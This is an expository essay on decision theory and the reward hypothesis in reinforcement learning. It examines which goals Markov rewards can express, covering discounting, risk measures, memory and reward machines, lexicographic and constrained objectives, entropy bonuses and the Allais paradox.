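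The proof uses a theorem by John Harsanyi, which implies that the combined value must be a weighted sum of the separate values, plus a constant. Let the weights be w₁ and w₂. Take two continuations that differ by 1 under the first objective and tie under the second. Their combined values differ by w₁. Delaying both continuations by one step changes this difference to w₁γ₁, so the combined discount must be γ₁. Swapping the objectives shows that it must also be γ₂, so the two discounts must be equal. A household robot that serves a patient and an impatient person therefore can't combine their objectives in this way and ignore the past.

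Pitis solves this by letting the weights depend on the past. After each transition, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount, so it stores only one number per objective. If the procrastinator plays on the first day, its weights become 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Playing on the second day is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and working is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the agent chooses to work.

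This makes the agent consistent, but the robot would soon hardly take the impatient person into account. After ten steps, that person's objective has a weight of about 0.001, compared with 0.35 for the other. Pitis objects that later decision makers would have to carry out the preferences of the first one. One proposed compromise resets the weights every N steps, and another lets them drift back towards their initial values. Both give up some dynamic consistency.

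### Penalising variance

Designers who dislike risk sometimes subtract a penalty for variance from the expected return. With G for the total reward and λ for the size of the penalty, the score of a policy is

E(G) − λVar(G).

Bowling and colleagues give an example in which the agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 that it can't control and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Let the first reward be equally likely to be 0 or 1, and let λ = 4.

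| Policy | Possible totals | Mean | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Choose the opposite of the first reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The better policy has to remember the first reward. They think the example violates the fifth axiom and that richer observations can solve the problem.

However, the goal also violates independence, which they don't mention. A guaranteed total of 2 scores 2 and a guaranteed total of 1 scores 1, so the total of 2 is better. Mixing each of them, half and half, with the same third history, whose total is also 1, reverses this order. The first mixture gives 1 or 2 with equal probability and scores 0.5, while the second always gives 1 and scores 1. These mixtures are the two policies in the table, so the original example already contains the violation.

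No utility over histories can represent this goal, even with added memory. Memory does allow a reward that makes the right policy optimal in this environment, for example by rewarding the agent for choosing the opposite of the first reward. But no such reward ranks all the policies correctly. Suppose a policy chooses 1 after a first reward of 0, and chooses 1 with probability 0.75 after a first reward of 1. Its lottery is a mixture of the two in the table, so any expected utility must place it between them, but its actual score is about 0.44, below both.

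Conditional value-at-risk is another popular measure of risk, and it also violates independence. It is the average total over the worst share τ of outcomes. If τ is one half, a certain total of 1 is better than a certain total of 0. But if we mix each of them half and half with a total of −10, the worst half is −10 in both cases, and they tie. A method from 2011 by Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott still finds the best policy. As Ávila Pires and colleagues explain, it starts the running total at some number c and maximises the expected value of min(c + G, 0), which counts only shortfalls below zero. The best conditional value-at-risk is the maximum over c of

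−c + (1/τ) × (highest expected value of min(c + G, 0)).

The right c depends on the environment, so the method solves the problem in one environment at a time and doesn't provide a single reward that expresses the goal in all of them.

Aversion to risk can be compatible with all five axioms. Suppose the utility of a total x is 1 − 2⁻ˣ, so each extra unit adds half as much as the one before. A certain total of 1 is worth 0.5, and a fair toss between 0 and 2 is worth only 0.375. If transition t earns 1, then

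u(t·h) = 0.5 + 0.5u(h),

which is the equation in the Markov Reward Theorem, with a reward of 0.5 and a discount of 0.5. (A transition that loses 1 would need a discount of 2, so the fifth axiom holds only if there are no losses.) Ávila Pires and colleagues report a related result by Marthe and colleagues from 2024. For undiscounted tasks of limited length, linear and exponential utilities of the total are the only ones that standard step-by-step methods can maximise without memory of past rewards.

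### Adding memory to the observations

The Markov Reward Theorem holds for any set of transitions, so we can change what counts as a transition. For the press-once goal, we can add a counter to each observation that shows zero, one, or more than one press. The first, second and later presses are then three different transitions, with rewards of 1, −1 and 0 respectively.

The entailment case needs even less. If the observation in the right state includes the action the agent took in the left state, the reward can be 1 when the second action differs from the first. The richer observation increases the number of transitions from four to six.

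A reward machine generalises these examples. It has finitely many internal states, each transition can change its state, and the reward depends on both the transition and the machine's current state. The machine's state would be part of the agent's own observations for subjective goals and part of the designer's observations for objective goals. In an appendix, Bowling and colleagues suggest that their theorem could cover such goals if the fifth axiom were restricted to histories in which the machine's states follow correctly from the transitions, but they don't work out this version.

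Some restriction of this kind is useful, because the original axiom also covers histories that can't occur. In one such history, the agent presses the key twice and the counter shows zero both times. With a discount of 1, the rewards above give this history a utility of 2, and a designer who accepts the original axiom has to accept that value. A history with n such presses has utility n, so utility is unbounded, even though every possible history of the press-once goal has utility 0 or 1.

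We can restore the bound by changing the discounts. If the first press has reward 1 and discount 0.5, and the second has reward −2 and discount 0, then one press is still worth 1 and two are still worth 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = 0. But repeating the impossible press is now worth less than 2, however often the agent does it. The two versions agree on every possible history, so those histories no longer determine the discount. Pitis faces the same problem with the combined discount of several objectives, and leaves the value of that discount as an open normative question.

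If the designer can see the counter and the agent can't, she can compute the right rewards, but the agent may still be unable to act well. Suppose the agent always sees the same thing, remembers nothing and has ten steps. Its best policy is to press with probability 0.1 at each step, which gives it only about a 39% chance of pressing exactly once. If it could see the counter, it could succeed every time.

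### Keeping a running total

Many goals concern how much reward the agent has collected so far. Ávila Pires and colleagues give the example of collecting a chosen number of apples. They add a running total, which they call the stock, to the agent's state. If the target is three apples, the stock starts at −3 and each apple adds 1. The goal is to finish with the stock as close to zero as possible, so the utility is minus its distance from zero. Without discounting, collecting an apple earns a reward of 1 while the stock is negative and −1 after that.

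This lets one agent pursue many goals. An agent that has learned to act well for every value of the stock will collect two apples if the designer starts the stock at −2. In their experiments, a single trained agent could obtain a range of chosen scores in the video game Pong.

If there is a discount γ, the stock c changes after a reward r to

(c + r)/γ.

Dividing by γ at each step keeps the stock in the units of the current step. With γ = 0.9, an agent that starts at −3 and finds no apples for ten steps has a stock of about −8.6, because an apple at that point counts for only 0.35 of an apple at the start. The stock can therefore grow in magnitude without limit even if the agent collects nothing.

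A running total often contains more information than the rewards require. For the three-apple goal without discounting, a counter that stops at three is enough. An apple earns 1 if the counter shows zero, one or two, and −1 if it already shows three.

### Finding the smallest memory

One can derive the memory from the preferences, instead of guessing a suitable counter, by using the rule that Haskell uses to merge equivalent histories. For the press-once goal over a fixed number of steps, this rule gives the same three cases: no press, one press, and more than one. After the last step, it also merges no press with two presses, because both have utility 0 and the agent has no decisions left.

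Under the paper's axioms and some technical conditions, any other memory that allows a step-by-step evaluation must make at least the same distinctions. Haskell's proof doesn't require expected utility, so it applies to some attitudes to risk that violate independence.

The smallest memory needed to compute rewards can be even smaller. If the final utility is minus the distance from three apples, Haskell's rule separates a history with three apples from one with five, because their utilities are 0 and −2. But one more apple lowers the utility by 1 in both cases. Since a reward is a change in utility, a reward machine can use the same state for both histories.

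### Which kinds of memory keep the reward bounded?

A counter with k values multiplies the number of observations by at most k. The set of transitions T stays finite, so the reward is still bounded. The same is true of any reward machine.

A running total can take infinitely many values, which makes T infinite. Whether the reward is bounded then depends on the utility. For the distance from three apples, each apple earns 1 or −1, so the reward is bounded anyway. But suppose the utility is minus the squared distance. If the agent already has n apples, the next one changes the utility by

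(n − 3)² − (n − 2)² = 5 − 2n.

The hundred-and-first apple has a reward of −195, and the rewards have no lower limit. In general, without discounting, the reward stays bounded if the rewards that go into the total are bounded and there is a limit to how steeply utility can change with the total.

With several objectives, whether the reward stays bounded depends on the combined discount. At each step, each objective's stored weight is multiplied by its own discount divided by the combined one. For the procrastinator, a combined discount of 0.9 keeps the weight on work at 1 and shrinks the weight on play, so no reward exceeds 0.5. With a combined discount of 0.5, the weight on work grows by a factor of 1.8 at each step, and after 20 steps a day of work has a reward of over 38,000. Each possible history has the same utility under both versions. Pitis mentions the highest individual discount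 as one possible choice for the combined discount, and boundedness is a good reason to prefer it.

With that choice, the procrastinator can also use a finite counter if a small error is acceptable. After eight steps, the weight on play is below 0.01. If the agent rounds it to zero from then on, no history's utility changes by more than 0.004, and the counter needs nine values.

If observations contain the full history, T is infinite even when the agent started with only two possible transitions. The reward is then bounded only if there is a limit to how much one step can change the utility. Haskell's memory can also take infinitely many values, because consumption can be any amount in an interval. But utility stays bounded because the number of periods is finite, the possible histories form a compact set and utility is continuous.

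### Does unlimited memory make the hypothesis trivial?

If an observation may contain the full history, a history-dependent reward becomes a Markov reward, so every goal that satisfies the four expected-utility axioms has a Markov reward. A critic could reasonably say that the fifth axiom no longer excludes anything, because a designer whose goal violates it can always redefine the observations.

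This is true of the fifth axiom, but the hypothesis still has some content, because no reward matches the variance penalty or the preference between two policies that never behave differently. With unlimited memory, the reward hypothesis becomes the claim that goals are rankings of what happens and that these rankings satisfy the expected-utility axioms. People have disputed both parts for decades.

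A stronger reply is that goals differ in how much memory they need. The person who values work and sleep needs none to compute her rewards. The press-once goal needs a memory with only three possible values, however long the agent runs. The goal of producing a record that reads the same forwards and backwards needs n bits after n steps. The difference matters in practice because a designer can easily build a three-valued counter, but a learner can't try all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ records of length 1,000. Abel and colleagues give a similar reason for studying Markov rewards: the number of possible histories grows so quickly with length that a reward on full histories may not be reasonable to learn. Temporal γ-indifference identifies the goals that need no extra memory.

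The amount of memory a goal needs depends on what the agent already observes. If a lamp by the key shows how often the agent has pressed the key, the press-once goal needs no further memory. To account for this, Haskell takes the physical state as given and reduces only the memory that the preferences require.

The number of different values a memory must distinguish is a better measure of its size than the number of real numbers it holds, because one real number with unlimited precision can store an entire history. For example, its decimal digits could record a 1 for each press and a 2 for each wait. "One extra number" can therefore mean anything from a small counter to a complete record of the past. Counting the values also shows whether T stays finite.

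## Which goals violate the expected-utility axioms, and what can replace a scalar reward?

Richer observations can repair a goal that violates only temporal γ-indifference, but not one that still violates an expected-utility axiom. Hardly anyone defends cyclic goals, which violate transitivity, so the dispute is about the other three axioms: completeness, continuity and independence.

### Values that cannot be compared

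In 2024, Abel and colleagues argued that a designer who expresses a goal as a reward has to reject two ideas from ethics. One is that some values, such as happiness and justice, are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. The other is that experiences such as a walk on the beach and a breakfast are incommensurable, meaning that no common unit measures both. Abel and colleagues quote the philosopher Ruth Chang as saying that a stick can't be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect, such as mass or length.

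Completeness requires only that a person can rank every pair of options. Someone who prefers any chance of a walk, however small, to any breakfast can do this without a common scale for the two. The common scale comes from all four axioms together. Someone who satisfies them doesn't need to have a scale in advance, because the probabilities at which she is indifferent between a gamble and a sure outcome create one.

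A small improvement can show whether someone is indifferent between two options or unable to compare them. Suppose a city council can't choose between a new court and a new park, and the architect improves the park by adding a bench. If the council had been indifferent, transitivity implies that it would now prefer the park with the bench to the court. If it still can't rank them, its preferences are incomplete.

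*Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) develops a version of expected utility for incomplete preferences. A better option still gets a higher number, but options the council can't compare may also get different numbers, such as 5 for the court and 4 for the park. An agent that maximises this utility never chooses an option when a strictly better one is available, but nobody can tell from the numbers which comparisons the council made.

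A set of utilities preserves this information. In *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2004), one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every utility in the set. If the council scores plans for justice and happiness, the court might get (3, 1), the park (1, 3) and the park with a bench (1, 3.2). The bench improves the park, but neither version of the park is comparable with the court. The theorem requires a compact space of outcomes. Any finite set is compact, such as all histories of up to 100 steps, but the theorem doesn't directly cover the infinite set of all histories.

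When such a set of utilities exists and temporal γ-indifference holds, we can apply the proof of the Markov Reward Theorem to each utility separately, because two lotteries are equally good only if every utility in the set gives them the same expected value. The goal becomes a set of Markov rewards that share a discount function. If there are finitely many transitions, each reward is bounded.

The agent still needs a rule for choosing when the rewards disagree. If it chooses arbitrarily, it may exchange the park with a bench for the court, and later exchange the court for the park without a bench. It never accepts an option worse than the one it gives up, but it ends up with something worse than it had at the start. It can avoid this by remembering what it has given up and refusing anything worse than those options, so an agent with incomplete preferences may need memory even when its rewards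 are Markov.

A forced choice doesn't show that the chosen option was at least as good as the alternatives, so defenders of completeness can't establish it by replying that an agent has to do something. Chang's remark suggests a better reply for engineers. A designer usually builds a machine for some purpose, and that purpose determines the respect in which she should compare its outcomes. This reply is less helpful for a machine with many purposes, where justice and happiness may both matter.

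### Outcomes that no gain can offset

The parcel owner who accepts a late delivery to avoid any chance of a crash, however small, violates continuity. In 1954, Melvin Hausner showed that expected utility can still represent preferences without this axiom, but each utility is a list of numbers in order of priority. The better list is the one with the larger number at the first position where the two differ. If the first number is minus the probability of a crash and the second is profit, then (−0.01, 5) is better than (−0.02, 1,000).

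*Beyond Scalar Rewards* extends Hausner's result to sequences of events. Its Theorem 4 is the Markov Reward Theorem with a constant γ and no continuity axiom, so the rewards are lists too. The theorem states that these lists are finite, relying on a version of Hausner's theorem that gives a finite list for any set of outcomes. But *Lexicographic Quasilinear Utility* (Nakamura, 2000) explains that Hausner's axioms in general give infinitely long lists. They guarantee finite lists only if the space of lotteries has finite dimension, which isn't the case for lotteries over infinitely many histories.

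Theorem 4 still holds if there are finitely many transitions. The derivation of its equation also works for infinite lists, and the equation makes every utility a weighted sum of the rewards for single transitions. With six transitions, for example, every utility combines the same six rewards, so six levels of priority are enough, and each number in the rewards is bounded. With infinitely many transitions, each could matter infinitely less than the one before, so no finite list would be enough.

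The paper's Theorem 3, which assumes memorylessness in place of temporal γ-indifference, can fail even with a single transition. Suppose the transition is a day of life, and a person compares two lotteries first by the chance of living at least one day, then, if those chances are equal, by the chance of living at least two days, and so on. Adding a day to the start of both lotteries makes the first chance 1 for both and moves every other comparison down one place, so the preference between them doesn't change. These preferences satisfy memorylessness and all the expected-utility axioms except continuity. But each day matters infinitely less than the one before, so no finite list of numbers can represent them. Nakamura gives a further axiom that limits the list to n numbers by limiting the number of priority levels.

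### Safety First

The Safety First axiom, proposed with the lexicographic theory, leads to utilities with exactly two numbers. It treats one outcome as a disaster and requires any lottery with a positive chance of disaster to be worse than any lottery with none. Continuity still holds among the safe lotteries. The disaster then has utility (−1, 0), and each safe outcome has utility (0, u), where u is an ordinary utility. The first number for a lottery is therefore minus the probability of disaster. Since u comes from the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, the construction also works for infinitely many histories.

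In *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory*, Herzberg (2009) had already proved a similar result for infinitely good outcomes, with Pascal's wager as the main historical example. Herzberg allows several such outcomes, each infinitely better than everything below it, and also gives a version that does not assume completeness.

To get rewards for single transitions, *Beyond Scalar Rewards* adds memorylessness. If the future has utility (x, y), then putting a safe transition t that doesn't end the process in front of it gives

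(x, (1 + x)r(t) + γ(t)y).

Here 1 + x is the probability that no disaster follows, so the reward for t counts only if the agent stays safe. For example, a future that is a disaster with probability 0.1 and otherwise an hour of sleep with reward 1 has utility (−0.1, 0.9). If an hour of work has reward 2 and discount 0.9, adding it before this future gives (−0.1, 0.9 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.9) = (−0.1, 2.61).

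Under these assumptions we can't also require temporal γ-indifference for all histories. Let t be the hour of work, A a disaster and B the empty history. The axiom requires indifference between

- work then disaster with probability 1/(1 + γ), and nothing otherwise;
- work with probability 1/(1 + γ), and a disaster otherwise.

A disaster is just as bad after an hour of work, so the two lotteries must have equal chances of disaster, which requires γ = 1. Both lotteries then give a disaster half the time. In the other half, the first gives nothing and the second gives an hour of work, so she is indifferent only if the work is worth nothing. The paper avoids this conflict by applying temporal γ-indifference only to safe lotteries.

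Strict priorities also have a practical drawback, because the second number matters only when two options tie exactly on the first. An agent that follows Safety First would give up any amount of useful work to reduce the chance of disaster from one in a billion to 0.999 in a billion. People don't treat even their own lives this way, since they accept a small risk of death when they cross a road to buy coffee. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* concedes that goals with no trade-offs may be uncommon in practice, and that a simpler scalar reward may be enough when the environment is known.

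A large enough penalty for disaster can make a scalar reward select the same best policy as a strict priority on avoiding disaster. Suppose the designer is choosing among finitely many policies, whose chances of disaster are either equal or differ by at least 0.001, and whose expected rewards before the penalty differ by at most 10. Any penalty above 10/0.001 = 10,000 is then large enough. But another environment may need a larger penalty. Even in this environment, two policies that randomise may differ in their chance of disaster by less than 0.001, so the penalty can rank them wrongly.

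Another response keeps continuity but changes what indifference means. The essay *VNM expected utility theory* suggests that a utility should represent only preferences comparable in strength to the strongest ones in a given context. Being "indifferent" about profit would then mean not caring enough about it to accept any extra chance of a crash. This allows a scalar utility only by leaving profit out, so the agent has no guidance when two plans are equally safe.

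### Constraints on averages

Engineers often state a goal as a constrained objective: maximise the expected total of one reward while keeping the expected total of another above some limit. Suppose a delivery robot should maximise profit, r₁, while its unused energy allowance, r₂, must be at least 0 on average. Any option that meets the limit is better than any option that doesn't. Let A, B and C be three options:

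| Option | Mean r₁ | Mean r₂ | Meets the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | yes |
| B | 3 | −1 | no |
| C | 0 | 1 | yes |
| Half A, half C | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| Half B, half C | 1.5 | 0 | yes |

A is better than B because B breaks the limit. If we mix each equally with C, both mixtures meet the limit, and the one with B is better because it earns more, so the preference reverses, which violates independence.

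The goal also violates continuity. Let D have means (3, 0) and E have means (0, −1), so that D is better than A and A is better than E. D for certain is better than A, but any mixture of D and E with a positive chance of E breaks the limit and is worse than A, so no probability makes the mixture exactly as good as A. Bowling and colleagues give their own examples of both violations, but the two are inconsistent because the history they call RR has to meet the limit in the first and break it in the second.

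If the robot can choose only between B and C, its best policy is to toss a fair coin, which earns 1.5. C alone earns 0, and B alone is not allowed. No scalar reward can reproduce this preference, because under expected utility a mixture is never better than both of its parts. If we add the two rewards with a weight of 1.5 on r₂, B is worth 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 and C is also worth 1.5. The fair coin is then optimal, but so is choosing B every time. With any other weight, the coin isn't optimal.

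Strict priorities don't have this problem, because they violate continuity but satisfy independence. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* proves that with finitely many states and all discounts below 1, there is a policy that never randomises, looks only at the current state and is best from every starting state. In constrained problems, the best policy may have to randomise, and the best policy of this simple kind may depend on where the agent starts. (The proof doesn't cover Safety First, which never discounts a disaster and so has a discount of 1 in its first number.)

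### Does the constraint survive a change of viewpoint?

Someone who cares about averages may reject independence. Bowling and colleagues answer with Sequential Consistency, an axiom they think is much harder to reject. Suppose a lottery C may begin with a history h, and we can change what follows h to either A or B while leaving the rest of C alone. The axiom requires the person to prefer the version with A exactly when she would prefer h followed by A to h followed by B if h were certain to occur. So her preference about what to do after h shouldn't change once h has happened.

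The constrained robot violates this. Suppose a fair coin toss gives the robot option C on tails and a choice between A and B on heads. Before the toss, planning to choose B is better because the plan has means of 1.5 and 0. After heads, B has means of 3 and −1, which breaks the limit, so a robot that reconsiders will abandon that plan and choose A.

The axiom as printed should be restricted to cases where h has positive probability in C, much as the independence axiom has a condition on p. If h can't occur in C, changing what follows h has no effect, so the unrestricted axiom would require the person to be indifferent between h·A and h·B for all A and B.

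Even after this repair, someone who rejects independence may not accept Sequential Consistency, because it is independence applied to chance events that the agent observes. If the agent observes the result of every coin toss, and the observation doesn't matter in itself, the two axioms exclude the same reversals. Sequential Consistency makes the drawback of a reversal easier to see, but it doesn't provide a separate reason to avoid one.

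How much this problem matters depends on why the designer cares about the average. For one robot on one day, it is strange to justify using extra energy after heads by what the robot would have saved after tails. But if a thousand robots each toss a coin, about half will see tails and save energy. The average limit then makes sense as a rule for the fleet, and each robot should keep to its plan after heads. The designer can also treat the robots' combined record as the history and limit the energy they actually use. Her goal then depends on what happens, so she can express it without violating independence.

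### Valuing the ability to choose

Many reinforcement learning methods violate independence in another way, by adding a bonus for the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads probability over its actions. With this bonus, the best policy is the softmax, or Boltzmann, policy, which chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(βQ(a)). Here Q(a) is the value of taking action a, including everything that follows, and a larger β concentrates more probability on the best actions.

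Suppose three actions have values 2, 1 and 0, and β = 1. The softmax policy chooses them with probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so their average value is 1.58. The entropy bonus adds 0.83, for a total of 2.41. This total is higher than the best action's value of 2, which violates independence, because under that axiom no mixture can be better than its best component.

Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, resolves the conflict by distinguishing chance from choice. Independence applies only to randomness from the environment, so lotteries range over plans in which the agent itself never randomises. Two other axioms govern how the agent chooses:

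- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the ratio between the probabilities of two actions depends only on the difference between their values. Also, the probability of an action depends only on how much value the agent would lose if that action were removed.
- Monotonicity: better actions have higher probabilities, and improving an action never lowers the value of having the choice.

(The first of these is a different axiom from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence, though Abel and colleagues use its name for theirs.) Pitis also assumes dynamic consistency, at least three actions, and that the rewards and discounts derived for plans without randomising still apply when the agent will randomise later. The agent must then use the softmax policy for some β, and the value of having the choice is

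(1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(a)),

which is the average value plus 1/β times the entropy. In the example, removing the worst action lowers this value from 2.41 to 2.31. The loss of 0.094 corresponds to a probability of 1 − exp(−0.094), or 0.09, as the axiom requires.

This approach keeps a scalar reward for each state and action, but the agent no longer maximises the expected sum of those rewards. Pitis concedes that the axioms assume the value of choice without explaining it. The axioms also don't determine β, because doubling every reward and halving β gives the same policy.

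The first axiom is also a poor fit when actions are near-duplicates. In Pitis's example, a language model has 11 equally good responses, but ten are paraphrases of one another. The softmax policy gives the paraphrases a combined probability of 91%, even though the 11 responses have only two distinct meanings.

An entropy bonus can make a finite value infinite if multipliers above 1 are possible. In another of Pitis's examples, a safe action has reward 10 and multiplier 0.5, and a risky one has reward −25 and multiplier 2. Without the bonus, the best policy is always to choose the safe action, which is worth 20. But the softmax policy always gives the risky action some probability, and if β is below about 0.38, the equation for the value has no finite solution. Horizon continuity, together with a technical condition, excludes such cases.

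### Do people's choices count against the axioms?

People often violate expected utility. A famous example, which the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953, involves two choices:

- $1 million for certain, or a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing;
- an 11% chance of $1 million, or a 10% chance of $5 million, with nothing otherwise.

Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. But within each choice, both options share an 89% chance of the same outcome, which is $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. The two choices are otherwise identical, and by independence the shared outcome shouldn't affect the decision.

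Bowling and colleagues consider the objection that such findings, including those of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, make their account of goals incomplete for humans. They reply that expressing a goal is different from the behaviour that emerges in pursuing it. A chess player who blunders still wants to win, and someone who misjudges a probability may choose a gamble that doesn't serve her goal.

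This reply works for mistakes, but it doesn't show that every violation is a mistake. Suppose someone understands the argument for independence and still makes both of Allais's choices, because she would hate to end up with nothing after turning down a certain million. Her choices then express what she wants. The theorem can't show that her real goal satisfies the axioms, because it assumes them.

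She can defend her choices differently if her preferences are over histories. If her observations include the options she was offered, then getting nothing after declining a certain $1 million is a different history from getting nothing in the second choice. She might assign these histories utilities of −2 and 0, with 1 for $1 million and 1.2 for $5 million. In the first choice, the certain million then has utility 1 and the gamble has expected utility 0.89 + 0.12 − 0.02 = 0.99. In the second, the options have expected utilities of 0.11 and 0.12, so both of her choices maximise expected utility. But if we may always add the rejected options to the outcome, independence rules out almost no choices.

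The distinction between goals and behaviour also does little to help a designer who has to learn someone's goal from their choices. If those choices violate the axioms, no scalar reward fits all of them. The designer must then decide which choices are mistakes, record more information in the histories, or give up the scalar reward.
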